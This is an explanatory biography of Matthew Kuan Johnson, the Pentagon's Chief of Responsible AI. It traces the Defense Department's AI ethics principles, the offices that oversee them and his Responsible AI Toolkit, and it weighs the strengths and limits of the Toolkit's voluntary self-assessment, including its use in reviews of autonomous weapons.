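# Matthew Kuan Johnson: professional biography of the Pentagon's Responsible AI chief

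## Who is Matthew Johnson, and what is the Pentagon's Responsible AI post?

Matthew Kuan Johnson is a moral philosopher and cognitive scientist who became Chief of Responsible AI at the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025). *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* (2025), an official biography from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, lists a BA in cognitive science from Yale, and an MPhil in cognitive science and a PhD in philosophy from Cambridge. He was a research fellow at Oxford and consulted for Google AI. He is easy to confuse with several other researchers named Matthew Johnson, including one who works at Google and another who studies human-machine teamwork, which is also one of this Johnson's specialties.

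The post belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central office for data and AI. The abbreviation also refers to the officer who runs it. The Chief of Responsible AI heads the division that produces tools, assessments, training and written guidance, and serves as the department's main technical adviser on responsible AI.

Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems lawful, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The department intended it partly to speed up the military's adoption of AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, the department reasoned in its 2022 plan that trust would overcome people's hesitancy about AI and so lead them to adopt it sooner.

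### The JAIC and the five principles

The Responsible AI post began in an older office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Defense Department established in a memorandum dated June 27, 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the JAIC reported to the department's Chief Information Officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Several of its first assignments, such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need repair, did not directly involve combat.

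Congress had a hand in what came next. A provision in a defense authorization act was part of what prompted the department to write ethical guidance for its AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. The drafting fell to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The board spent 15 months on it and consulted AI experts, current and former defense leaders and the public, as officials explained in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The Secretary of Defense adopted the resulting AI Ethical Principles on February 21, 2020. There are five:

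- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, and the methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
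- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system exists.
- Governable: engineers design systems so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The principles apply to both combat and office work. One system they cover is Maven, the department's flagship AI project since 2017, whose software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. For a system like this, the reliable principle means writing down what the software is for and testing it for that use. Tests on vehicles in open desert offer little assurance that the software can find vehicles under trees. The traceable principle means that an auditor can find out which images the developers used to train the software. The governable principle means,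 at a minimum, that the software has an off switch and that someone can recognize when to use it.

The five definitions leave much open to interpretation. Two rely on the word "appropriate", and none contains a number, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum amount of testing. A program manager could accept all five and still not know how to apply them. The JAIC gave the job of turning them into instructions to Alka Patel, its first chief of responsible AI.

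### The 2021 memorandum and the Pathway

On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks sent the department's senior leaders a memorandum on putting the principles into practice (Department of Defense, 2021). She reaffirmed all five and said that they covered AI "of any scale", including autonomous systems. The memorandum's main addition was a set of six "foundational tenets", each naming an area of work to do.

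Governance meant oversight and accountability at the top of the department and in each of its parts. Under warfighter trust, Hicks asked for training and a testing framework that would include real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. Under the product and acquisition lifecycle, she asked for tools and risk management at every stage of building or buying a system. Requirements validation meant writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems. This is probably where the policy could have the most effect, because contractors build what the requirements specify. The last two tenets covered an "ecosystem" of allies, universities and companies, and a workforce trained in Responsible AI.

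Hicks made the JAIC the coordinator and created a Responsible AI Working Council to draft a strategy and implementation plan. Its members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equivalent rank from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and more than a dozen headquarters offices. The first version was due in 90 days and the final version in 150 days, on October 23, 2021.

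The plan came out in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline. The JAIC's Responsible AI chief had left three weeks before the deadline, and the JAIC had since become part of the CDAO. Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO on December 8, 2021, and it opened on February 1, 2022. It also absorbed the Defense Digital Service, the Office of Advancing Analytics and the office of the Chief Data Officer. In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks transferred the merged offices' existing authorities to the new officer and set June 1, 2022 as the target for full operation.

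The merger also moved the Pentagon's AI staff higher in the department's hierarchy. The JAIC had begun under the Chief Information Officer, while the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said this arrangement was meant to produce an "empowered" office. The arrangement lasted until August 2025, when the department placed the CDAO under its research and engineering chief.

Most of the later work is based on the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It groups 64 "lines of effort", or pieces of work, under Hicks's six tenets and assigns each line of effort to a particular organization in the department. Many concern the tools, processes and resources that a project team needs to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. One product was the Responsible AI Toolkit. Johnson became chief architect of this set of assessments and checklists.

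### Who does the work, and what the chief can decide

Under the Pathway, the CDAO writes guidance and policy and provides shared tools and training. The components, which include the armed services and the defense agencies, carry out the lines of effort assigned to them and find their own money and staff to do so. CDAO officials described this to GAO as a "federated" approach. They said one of the first lines of effort completed was for each component to designate or hire its own Responsible AI lead.

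The department reported 378 separate uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Even at full strength, 10 people could not examine 378 projects closely, so it is hard to see what a central office could have done except write a checklist that project teams might use.

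The drawback of this design is that the Responsible AI chief can decide rather little alone. The clearest evidence is the CDAO's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), which Hicks approved and which took effect on November 18, 2024. It gives the officer the task of applying the AI Ethical Principles, as part of a wider duty to lead on AI assurance, the testing, evaluation and monitoring that give people justified confidence in a system. The charter lists a principal deputy and a senior acquisition executive by title under the officer, but its sections on duties, relationships and authorities do not mention a Chief of Responsible AI.

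Under the charter, the officer can also establish department policy through formal instructions, but cannot delegate that power to anyone below. A Responsible AI chief can therefore draft a policy and argue for it, but the officer has to issue it. Johnson's biographies are a little imprecise about this. According to the official one from 2025, his division "produced and issued" the department's guidance on generative AI. According to a later one, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the division issued the department's "policy". If "policy" here means a formal instruction, the division may well have written it, but under the charter only the officer had the authority to issue it.

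The officer's authority is also limited, because the officer must go through the civilian secretary of the relevant military department to assign a task to someone in the Army, Navy or Air Force. Within the CDAO, the Responsible AI Division shares responsibility for policy. Officials told GAO that a separate Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy and revise existing policy, and that the Capabilities and Development Branch plans to gather lessons from Responsible AI tools across the department.

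The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) quotes the CDAO's description of the Toolkit as a "voluntary process." The principles bind the whole department, but project teams were free to meet them without using the Toolkit.

For most of the CDAO's early years, even these arrangements were unclear to the people working under them. Hicks had wanted a charter by June 1, 2022. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported on November 14, 2024 that it was still overdue, and that officials in both the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's organization blamed the missing policy for confusion about who was responsible for what. The charter took effect four days later, almost two and a half years late. Under the charter, the CDAO reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, but GAO and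 the Congressional Research Service both describe an officer who answered to the deputy secretary until August 2025.

So the post is advisory, but it also includes building tools. The chief can write guidance for project teams, build the software they use to document their work, and brief the officials who make the decisions. Nothing in the charter lets the chief stop a system. The advice's influence depends on whether the CDAO backs it and whether the services find it useful, and the chief controls neither.

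### Alka Patel and Diane Staheli

Two people led Responsible AI before Johnson, first Alka Patel and then Staheli. Patel had a law degree and an MBA and came from Carnegie Mellon University and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. News reports call the job by several names, including "AI ethics lead" and "Responsible AI Lead", but FedScoop's *DOD’s AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs* gives the title as "chief of responsible AI", which Staheli and Johnson later held.

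Patel's last day was October 1, 2021. MeriTalk, a trade publication, took the day from Patel's LinkedIn post, and Leishman (2021), in *Alka Patel Steps Down as DOD’s AI Ethics Policy Chief*, confirms the year. Patel's start date is less certain. MeriTalk puts it in January 2020, but FedScoop puts it just after the department adopted its principles, which would be late February. Patel wrote of having spent 20 months in the job, which would mean starting at the beginning of February 2020, so MeriTalk's date fits a little better.

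Patel spent much of that time drafting guidance on how to carry out the principles, but left before it was finished. Patel also led a "responsible AI champions" program that trained employees across the department in AI ethics, and Hicks told the JAIC to base the Working Council's training on it. Patel saw ethics as everyone's job rather than one for specialists, telling FedScoop in September 2020, "Frankly, it is all part of our jobs." The Pathway's division of labor follows much the same idea.

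The post then stayed vacant for months. When the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) named Diane Staheli to lead its Responsible AI Division in 2022, DefenseScoop reported that "nearly nine months" had passed since Patel's exit. The gap was probably closer to eight months. The CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022) places her arrival just weeks before the office reached full operation and held its first symposium that June, which suggests May, whereas nine months from October 1 would run to July. The exact date of her arrival remains unclear.

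Staheli was an engineer by training, with master's degrees in software engineering and in human factors, the study of how people use machines. MeriTalk reported that she had worked for more than 11 years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center. Constellation Research's *Diane Staheli* credits her with launching both the Pathway and the Toolkit. Hicks had ordered the Pathway a year before Staheli arrived, but she was there for its release. She was also the first US representative on NATO's Data and AI Review Board, a seat Johnson later took.

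Staheli went from the Pentagon to the White House, where she worked for the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. By April 2026 she was back at Lincoln Laboratory, according to the USCC's *Diane Staheli, MIT Lincoln Laboratory* (2026), a witness biography for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Neither biography gives the date she left the CDAO. The closest evidence is a photograph, Payne's *Dr. Matt Johnson, Acting RAI Chief, Leads Session on the Responsible AI* (2024), which identifies Johnson as acting chief at a session on the Toolkit in Washington on February 21, 2024.

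## How did a moral philosopher come to work on defense AI?

Johnson began by researching emotion and character. By September 2021 he was giving talks at Oxford on the ethics of technology, and by February 2024 he was running Responsible AI at the Pentagon. Little is known about the time in between. His official biographies do not state when he joined the Defense Department, what his first job there was or why he made the move.

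### Yale and Cambridge

Johnson studied cognitive science at Yale, graduating magna cum laude, and took a master's degree (MPhil) at Cambridge. He then did a PhD in moral philosophy there on a Gates scholarship, which funds postgraduates from outside the United Kingdom. His Gates Cambridge alumni profile, *Matthew Johnson*, lists him at Clare College in the 2015 cohort.

The sources differ on the subject of Johnson's MPhil. The Gates Cambridge profile lists social psychology, as do an undated Center for Hebraic Thought biography written while Johnson was at Oxford and a biography from Johnson's time as chief, for the University of Pennsylvania's PRECISE Industry Day. The official 2025 biography lists cognitive science. Social psychology is probably right. The official biography gives a single subject for the Cambridge and Yale degrees together, so its writer may have merged the two.

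Johnson's PhD most likely dates from 2020. The Gates Cambridge profile is undated, but it places the PhD "earlier this year" and uses the same phrase for an article in a journal's January 2020 issue. The PhD could also date from 2019, since the journal put some of that issue online in November 2019. None of these biographies gives the title of the thesis.

Johnson also taught in Cambridge's philosophy and psychology departments. The profile lists two earlier posts, as a contributing scholar at the Yale Center for Faith and Culture and as an adjunct professor at Pepperdine University in California. It gives no dates for either, so they can only be placed before about 2020.

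### The papers on joy

Johnson's best-documented academic work is a review of research on joy, which opened a special issue of the *Journal of Positive Psychology* in January 2020. Ten responses followed, then a reply from Johnson. The psychologist Robert Emmons, who edited both the issue and the journal, wanted to start a science of joy with its own standard measures. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Emmons and colleagues had drafted a 34-item questionnaire, with questions such as how often in the past week a person had felt like rejoicing or frolicking.

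Johnson's review sorted the existing research by the kind of thing joy might be. *On the Virtue of Joy* (2022), a post on the blog Experimental Theology, lists the four options as an emotion, a mood, a disposition and a "spiritual fruit". A mother who sees her son come home from a war feels joy as an emotion. If she still feels joyful the next day, about nothing in particular, she is in a joyful mood. Someone who feels joy easily and often has a disposition to it. In Christian theology, a spiritual fruit is a quality that the Holy Spirit produces in a person. Emmons's questionnaire would probably measure joy better as an emotion or a mood than as a spiritual fruit.

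The commentators disagreed about a more basic question, whether joy is distinct from other positive emotions. Johnson set out their positions in his reply, *Joy* (2019). The philosopher Robert Roberts held that joy is the basic positive emotion, and that hope, gratitude and relief are forms of it. In his account, joy consists of two judgments, that something good is happening and that one wants it to happen, and a person need not feel anything. The psychologist Philip Watkins held that joy is a separate emotion. He had used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which survey answers rise and fall together, and found that joy separated from gratitude, calm and interest. He concluded that people feel joy when they see a situation as bringing them closer to something or someone they value.

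Roberts counts a driver's relief at braking just in time to avoid a crash as a kind of joy, but Watkins probably wouldn't, because the driver has come no closer to anything. Two other commentators, Pamela King and Brad Strawn, thought joy might be better understood as a virtue, in which case neither account would be quite right.

Johnson left open which account of joy was right. He argued that researchers could not trust surveys in which people report their own joy until they had mapped its different forms, and what each is a response to, and settled on a clear definition. His example was the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll that asked people how often they felt joy. If one person takes the word to mean contentment and another ecstasy, a researcher learns very little from comparing their answers.

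This seems right, but researchers can't finish defining joy before they start measuring it. Watkins's best evidence that joy is a separate emotion came from measuring it. Emmons, at least, shared Johnson's worry. According to *Progressing the construct of enjoyment*, a later paper on a neighboring concept, he thought the difficulty of defining joy might be one reason psychologists had neglected it.

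Johnson's second priority was a standard way to produce joy in an experiment. Gratitude researchers could already ask some participants to keep a gratitude journal and compare them with participants who did not, which let them test what gratitude causes as well as what it correlates with. Joy had no equivalent, although commentators proposed art, mindfulness and body-based exercises. Johnson also wanted studies across more cultures and kinds of people.

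Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso, a psychologist at Pepperdine, objected that the review put so much weight on how people interpret their situation that it might rule out joy in babies and in people who do not speak. Johnson agreed that researchers should study these groups, and pointed to Watkins's argument that interpreting a situation does not always require language. That answers the objection in principle, but it does not give researchers a way to find out how a baby interprets a situation.

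A second disagreement concerned suffering. Krumrei-Mancuso (2020), in *Reflections on the science of joy*, argued that hardship may promote joy. Johnson's review had raised a nearly opposite possibility, that some people numb themselves to joy because losing it hurts. The question came up again with survey data from another commentator, Lynn Underwood, in which many Americans often felt certain kinds of joy but a sizeable share rarely did. Underwood thought that suffering increases a person's capacity for joy, so perhaps those who rarely felt it had suffered less. In the reply, Johnson kept both explanations open and added that people may mean different things by "joy" and that some may have a lower natural level of it. He didn't try to choose among the four. A study could test numbing against Underwood's explanation, because people should feel less joy after a painful loss if they numb themselves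 and more if Underwood is right.

Johnson objected most strongly to the idea, favored by several commentators, that joy comes from a match between events and one's true self. He pointed out that people take pleasure in a rival's failure and that an addict may feel joy in giving in. He suspected that such "pathologically afflicted" joys are weaker and shorter than joys that fit a person's deepest desires, but said this needed research. He then raised a harder case, Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who takes evil as his good. If joy comes from acting on one's deepest desires, Satan's joy in evil should be deep. Johnson left the puzzle unsolved, though he noted that in the speech in question Satan passes through fear, anger, envy and despair, but never joy.

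Later researchers have used the papers, but the field the papers were meant to launch is still small. *The complexities of joy*, a 2025 study of British adults, cites Johnson when distinguishing joy from happiness and describes joy as underexplored. In a 2026 essay for the University of Notre Dame, Emmons called the science of joy "incipient".

### Oxford, Google and AI ethics

Johnson's next known post was at Oxford, where he was a research fellow in the Theology and Religion Department and an associate member of the philosophy department. He worked at the Oxford Character Project, which runs programs to develop character and leadership in students. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Oxford Character Project* describes a three-year grant to the project for year-long groups that would take up to 168 postgraduates.

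The only firm date for the fellowship comes from a conference at Oriel College, Oxford, on September 10–12, 2021. The program, the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues' *Virtues in the Digital World* (2021), lists Johnson as a research fellow of the project and co-author of two papers. In one, he and the philosopher Lani Watson asked whether working closely with machines makes engineers more like the machines, for better or worse, rather than the more common question of how far engineers can make machines resemble humans. They called for more studies. The other paper, with the philosopher Rachel Siow Robertson, was about honesty online, including how the way a platform works can make honesty difficult for people who want to be honest.

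The details of Johnson's consulting for Google AI are much harder to establish. The official biography mentions it in half a sentence, without dates, a subject or a team name. The Gates Cambridge profile and the Oxford-era biography don't mention it, which may mean that it came later or only that Johnson left it out.

Two publications from 2023 give the fullest picture of his AI ethics outside government. *Moral Education in and for Virtual Spaces*, a book chapter by Robertson and Johnson, is about how online life makes it hard to develop a good character. *A Co-Liberatory Framework for Big Data*, an article by Johnson and Robertson in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, extended the argument to the people who build the technology.

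The article is about algorithms that find patterns in large amounts of data and use them to make predictions. Some of the harms it describes affect people's circumstances. For example, a company might train a hiring algorithm on data about its past successful employees, most of them white men. The algorithm may favor white men, and removing race and sex from the data won't necessarily fix this, because an Ivy League degree can stand in for both. The recruiter may also be unable to tell a rejected applicant why the algorithm turned them down. The department's equitable and traceable principles address similar problems.

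Johnson and Robertson were more interested in harm to character. They described three kinds of integrity that online systems can damage. The first is a person's grip on the truth, which suffers when misleading material fills search results. The second is the ability to act on one's commitments. A system may keep showing gambling content to an addict who is trying to stop, because that content holds the addict's attention. The third is unity among a person's beliefs, desires and commitments. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to get healthy may end up only running, because that is all the tracker records. They argued that engineers suffer too, because treating users as bundles of data trains engineers not to notice what their products do to people.

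The article compares this with the biblical idea of the sins of the fathers. Each user clicks freely, but the clicks train the algorithm, which then steers the next users toward the same choices. Everyone involved is therefore responsible, though not equally. As an answer, the article proposes "co-liberation", a term from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism*, using it to mean freeing users and engineers together. The goal is joy, which Johnson this time defines as an intense fulfilment that comes from recognizing a deep alignment between oneself and some good in the world.

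Johnson and Robertson's practical proposals are uneven. They wanted designers to measure the quality of people's engagement as well as the amount. They also suggested that companies regularly delete personal data, on the model of the biblical Jubilee year, when creditors forgave debts and owners freed slaves. This would give the gambling addict a fresh start, but they admitted that it would also wipe out profiles people had built with care. Their third proposal, to train algorithms on artificial data that represents virtuous online behavior, is the weakest, because someone has to decide what counts as virtuous. Johnson and Robertson left that question to future discussion with philosophers and scholars of religion.

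The article does not mention defense, and it is fairly critical of the methods Johnson would use at the Pentagon. Johnson and Robertson argued that technical fixes would not solve the main problems if the whole system encouraged harm, and that adopting the right principles or rules was not enough. At the Pentagon, Johnson's job was largely to turn five principles into assessments and technical tools.

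### Arrival at the Pentagon

Johnson's biographies suggest that he moved toward AI gradually. The Gates Cambridge profile lists his subjects as ethics, empathy, embodiment and the emotions. The Oxford-era biography lists moral perception, character formation, joy and, last, AI ethics. By 2025, the list in his biography from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office no longer included joy or theology, and it began with AI-enabled autonomy and generative AI. People tailor biographies to their audience, so his interests may have changed less than the lists did. None of the three biographies connects his research on joy with military AI.

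No dated record places Johnson at the JAIC, where the Responsible AI post began, and the official biographies do not mention him working there. He was at Oxford in mid-September 2021, and the CDAO replaced the JAIC in February 2022, so a job at the JAIC would have had to fit into less than five months or overlap with his Oxford fellowship. Alka Patel, not Johnson, led AI ethics at the JAIC.

The earliest dated record of Johnson at the Pentagon is a set of slides from February 20, 2024, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna 2024), which gives his titles as Acting Chief of Responsible AI and chief architect of the Toolkit. He must have arrived earlier, since designing the Toolkit would have taken months. Diane Staheli was still chief in December 2022, when she told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that her team's first step was to work out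 what tools it needed. Johnson therefore probably did much of the design work in 2023 and joined that year or the year before. The *Zygon* article still describes him as an Oxford researcher in September 2023, but journals often print the affiliation an author had when submitting, so this is weak evidence that he was still at Oxford.

Johnson was still acting chief on April 4, 2024, when DefenseScoop published an interview with him (Vincent, 2024, *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews*). An undated GovCon Wire report also calls him acting chief at an industry summit held after June 2023. He was no longer acting but chief by July 2025, the date of his official biography.

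## What did Johnson build at the Pentagon, and what did Johnson argue for?

Johnson's main product at the Pentagon was the Responsible AI Toolkit, a website where a project team answers questions about its AI system and finds software to deal with the problems that come up. The CDAO released it on November 14, 2023. The office made it public hoping to be more open about its approach, according to the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023).

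Johnson had the title of chief architect of the Toolkit, but he did not build it alone. *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, credits the Responsible AI Division, the department's Responsible AI Working Council, and experts from universities, companies and government. They drew on earlier work, including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is unclear which parts of the Toolkit were Johnson's work.

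The builders read the five AI Ethical Principles phrase by phrase and listed the kinds of tools each phrase required. For example, the governable principle includes an ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". For software that detects objects, the Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* translates part of this into tools that estimate whether the software is competent to judge a particular image. Johnson may have influenced this reading of the principles, since close reading is ordinary work for a philosopher. The builders also surveyed existing tools and standards and compared them with their list to find which tools were missing.

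### How the assessment works

The questions follow a system through seven stages, which the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* lists as intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment and use. Across these stages, the team does six kinds of work, whose initials spell SHIELD:

- Set foundations: find the laws, policies and risks that matter for the project.
- Hone operationalizations: turn them into things the team can measure.
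- Improve and innovate: use tools to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate status: test how far the system meets its goals.
- Log for traceability: keep the documents in order and record lessons for other projects.
- Detect via continuous monitoring: watch for worsening performance after deployment.

A list of "Statements of Concern" connects all this work. Each describes a possible problem or opportunity in a sentence or two, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. One sample statement from the Department of Defense describes the concern that users will adapt a system for new purposes. The suggested response is to appoint someone to monitor how people use it and to assess the risk of each new use.

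Some questions are labeled "gate", meaning the team should settle them before moving to the next stage. The team often has to set its own standard for this, such as how accurate the system must be. The stated reason is that people on the project know best what is appropriate for their case.

The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* explains who is responsible for answering each question. Labels show who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, whom the team must consult and whom it must inform. These people can include mission commanders, program managers, data scientists, testers, lawyers, and specialists in AI ethics and risk. A program manager therefore doesn't need to know everything about the system or guess which expert to ask. But one person may hold several roles in a small team, and the Toolkit is also meant for teams of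 one, so the person who does the work may also approve it.

The Toolkit came with a risk guide, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR). A team sorts its risks into six groups: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. It rates the probability of each risk from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and the consequence from "minor" to "extreme", then looks up the score in a table. In the Department of Defense's example, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12. If the team makes that risk very unlikely, the score falls to 4.

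The guide also covers systems that depend on one another. If one system has a social risk total of 7 and a 30% influence on a second system, the team adds 2.1 (30% of 7) to the second system's social total. The decision maker then chooses how much risk is acceptable. One example is a limit of 6 on each risk and 30 on each group, with no risk of harm to people or the environment, a condition a weapon could hardly meet.

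These numbers look more exact than they are. "Very unlikely" covers chances from about 0 to 20%, so an extreme outcome gets the same score whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in six. Adding up the scores also gives a higher total to a team that thinks of more risks, which is a bad incentive in a guide meant to make people look for them. The scoring probably works better as a way to start a discussion, and the department says that its questions are not pass-or-fail criteria.

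### An illustration: software that recognizes vehicles

This example is an illustration, not a real project. Suppose a team is developing software to find military vehicles in drone images.

At intake, the team looks up what went wrong in similar projects, works out which laws and policies apply, and names a senior official accountable for the risks. It also writes down what the software is for and when a person must approve its output. Suppose the team decides that the software will only point out possible vehicles and that an analyst will confirm each one.

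The team then turns these decisions into technical requirements and writes its Statements of Concern. One might be that the software will mistake civilian trucks for military ones in conditions it has not encountered before. The team rates this as likely and extreme, for a score of 12.

The Department of Defense's assessment questions require the team to re-examine its data. The team might find that nearly all its training images come from summer, so the software has had little training on snow, or that the people who labeled the images could not always tell an army truck from a farm truck. The team also has to decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed vehicle, and whether AI suits the task at all. One question is about things that are hard to define or measure. Johnson worried about this in surveys of joy too, but social scientists often ask about it, so the resemblance may be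 a coincidence.

By this point, the checklist has led the team to technical tools. Some estimate how uncertain the software is about each answer. Others flag images unlike those in the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The team collects winter images and adds an out-of-distribution detection tool to warn analysts about unfamiliar scenes. The Department of Defense's *RAI Tools List* has about 70 tools, most of them open-source. The department offers them as examples and does not endorse them, so the team still needs the usual approval before installing one.

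The team next tests the software against the problems on the Department of Defense's list, which include natural disturbances (fog, in this case), deliberate attacks, changes in the data over time and human error. It then tries the software on the hardware it will run on, trains the analysts and sets up a way to report mistakes. If the software now looks very unlikely to confuse the trucks, the score drops to 4. The team keeps checking after deployment, since an enemy may start using a new kind of vehicle.

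Finally, the team exports its answers as a PDF and combines them with its test results, data descriptions and updated list of concerns. The team can give this package to the authorizing official, who decides whether the software may operate. The official should find answers to many of their questions in it, but doesn't have to accept the result, because the Toolkit has no legal authority.

The questions have changed at least once. Another version on the same site, the Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit*, directs teams to the military's Joint Risk Analysis Methodology instead of DAGR. It also leaves out an item on procedures for ethical tradeoffs and the mention of "moral injuries" in a list of burdens on the people who build, use and oversee the system. Neither version has a date, but the DAGR version is probably older, since DAGR still appears in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI &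 The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024), a set of August 2024 slides from Johnson's division.

### The version for autonomous weapons

In early 2024, Johnson's team was developing another version for Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

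Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials twice, according to Scharre's (2023) commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Many systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases or ships by firing at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

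Each review has seven requirements, and the sixth applies to weapons that use AI. At the first review, the officials must verify that "plans are in place" to make the weapon consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 Pathway. At the second, they must verify that the deployment and use of the AI will be consistent with both. The directive does not define "consistent" or specify what evidence is enough. It leaves the CDAO and the research chief to work out "concrete, testable requirements".

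Johnson's version of the Toolkit was a way to fill this gap. He told Vincent in April 2024 that the review was "not optional", but that his team's version was a voluntary resource for showing that a weapon met the requirements. It would work much like the public Toolkit. A team using it would go from checklists to tools and package the results, either for the sixth requirement alone or for all of them. Because the requirements overlap, a single package covering them all would save the team from answering similar questions several times.

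The directive lets the CDAO set policy on how to show that AI systems follow the principles, so the head of the office, though not Johnson, could perhaps have made something like the Toolkit compulsory.

Johnson expected the finished version to be classified, and it is unclear whether his team completed it. Johnson and Hanna planned "mock reviews" to improve the paperwork. These might have been especially useful because real reviews seem to have been rare. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a review. In January 2023, campaigners against autonomous weapons asked how often the department had used the process, and officials said they couldn't comment on specific weapons.

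One of those campaigners, Mary Wareham, objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and made it easier for the United States to develop such weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association also thought that clearer rules would encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead. A toolkit that makes the reviews easier to prepare for would have the same effect. This is a serious objection for people who think the department should build fewer autonomous weapons, but Johnson would probably not have seen the effect as a fault, because he presented Responsible AI as a way to remove barriers to adoption and warned that innovating too slowly was itself a risk.

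### Johnson's case for tests and data

At an industry summit in 2024, Johnson made the general argument that organizations need to get from "high-level principles down to that implementation", as GovCon Wire quotes him, with processes, benchmarks, tests and metrics that let people show they are following the principles. This seems right, but the Toolkit does only part of this. It provides a process and suggests tools, but leaves most of the benchmarks to each team. The department said future versions would give more guidance on benchmarks for common kinds of models.

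He also said that the work had to involve industry, academia, civil society and "other impacted stakeholders" as well as governments. In answering the Toolkit's questions, teams list the people their system affects, plan how to hear from them and, if some are unavailable, look for someone to represent their views. A team working on a targeting system can hardly consult the people it might wrongly identify, who have the most to lose. Outsiders would also find it difficult to comment on a classified version of the Toolkit.

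In the DefenseScoop interview, Johnson called for data on how the review requirement in Directive 3000.09 affected "overall mission success". The directive was the first policy with a review process that required a project to show consistency with the principles. He hoped the results would improve the Toolkit and show whether other policies should have the same requirement. This was a good question to ask, but in his slides from two months earlier he described the directive as a "pathfinder/validation" for putting the requirement into more policies, which suggests that he already expected a favorable answer.

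A reliable answer would have been hard to get. If few weapons go through the reviews, there are few cases to learn from. The requirement also applies to every AI weapon under review, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with. Comparing teams that chose the Toolkit with teams that didn't would not solve the problem, because careful teams may be more likely to choose it.

A more basic worry is that a voluntary self-assessment can record compliance without ensuring it. A team writes its own concerns, often sets its own pass marks, and scores its own risks. The department promotes the paperwork as a way for project owners who come under scrutiny to show quickly that they took care and return to their mission. A team that cared more about its paperwork than about safety could produce a good file without making its system safe. The CDAO's public web page *Responsible AI* states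 that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the principles, but a voluntary toolkit cannot guarantee that.

Johnson and Hanna gave practical reasons for the Toolkit's design. Teams can pick out the parts they need because the department's projects vary so widely that one fixed set of questions would fit few of them. Existing assessments could overwhelm a small team, and they assumed expert knowledge that most teams lacked. Research on Responsible AI was also still changing, so the Toolkit had to change with it. In *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025), Johnson also presented a "Rapid Deployment" set of only the most essential questions.

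These are good reasons for a short and flexible toolkit, but not for having a team grade itself. The Toolkit is most convincing when someone outside the team checks the result, as the senior officials do under Directive 3000.09. Even without that check, it may help teams that want to do well. A team that learns early that its training images contain no snow can fix the problem cheaply, whatever its reasons for filling in the form.

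The department does not appear to have published figures on how many teams used the Toolkit or whether their systems worked better. DefenseScoop's 2024 article mentions "early success and widespread use" but gives no numbers. The slides from Johnson's division list tracking the effect on missions as an aim but include no results. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of budget documents, mentions several pilots and validation exercises planned for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which might have produced such figures. The most direct test would be to give the Toolkit to some teams at random and have independent testers count the faults in every team's system. There is no public evidence that the department has tried this.

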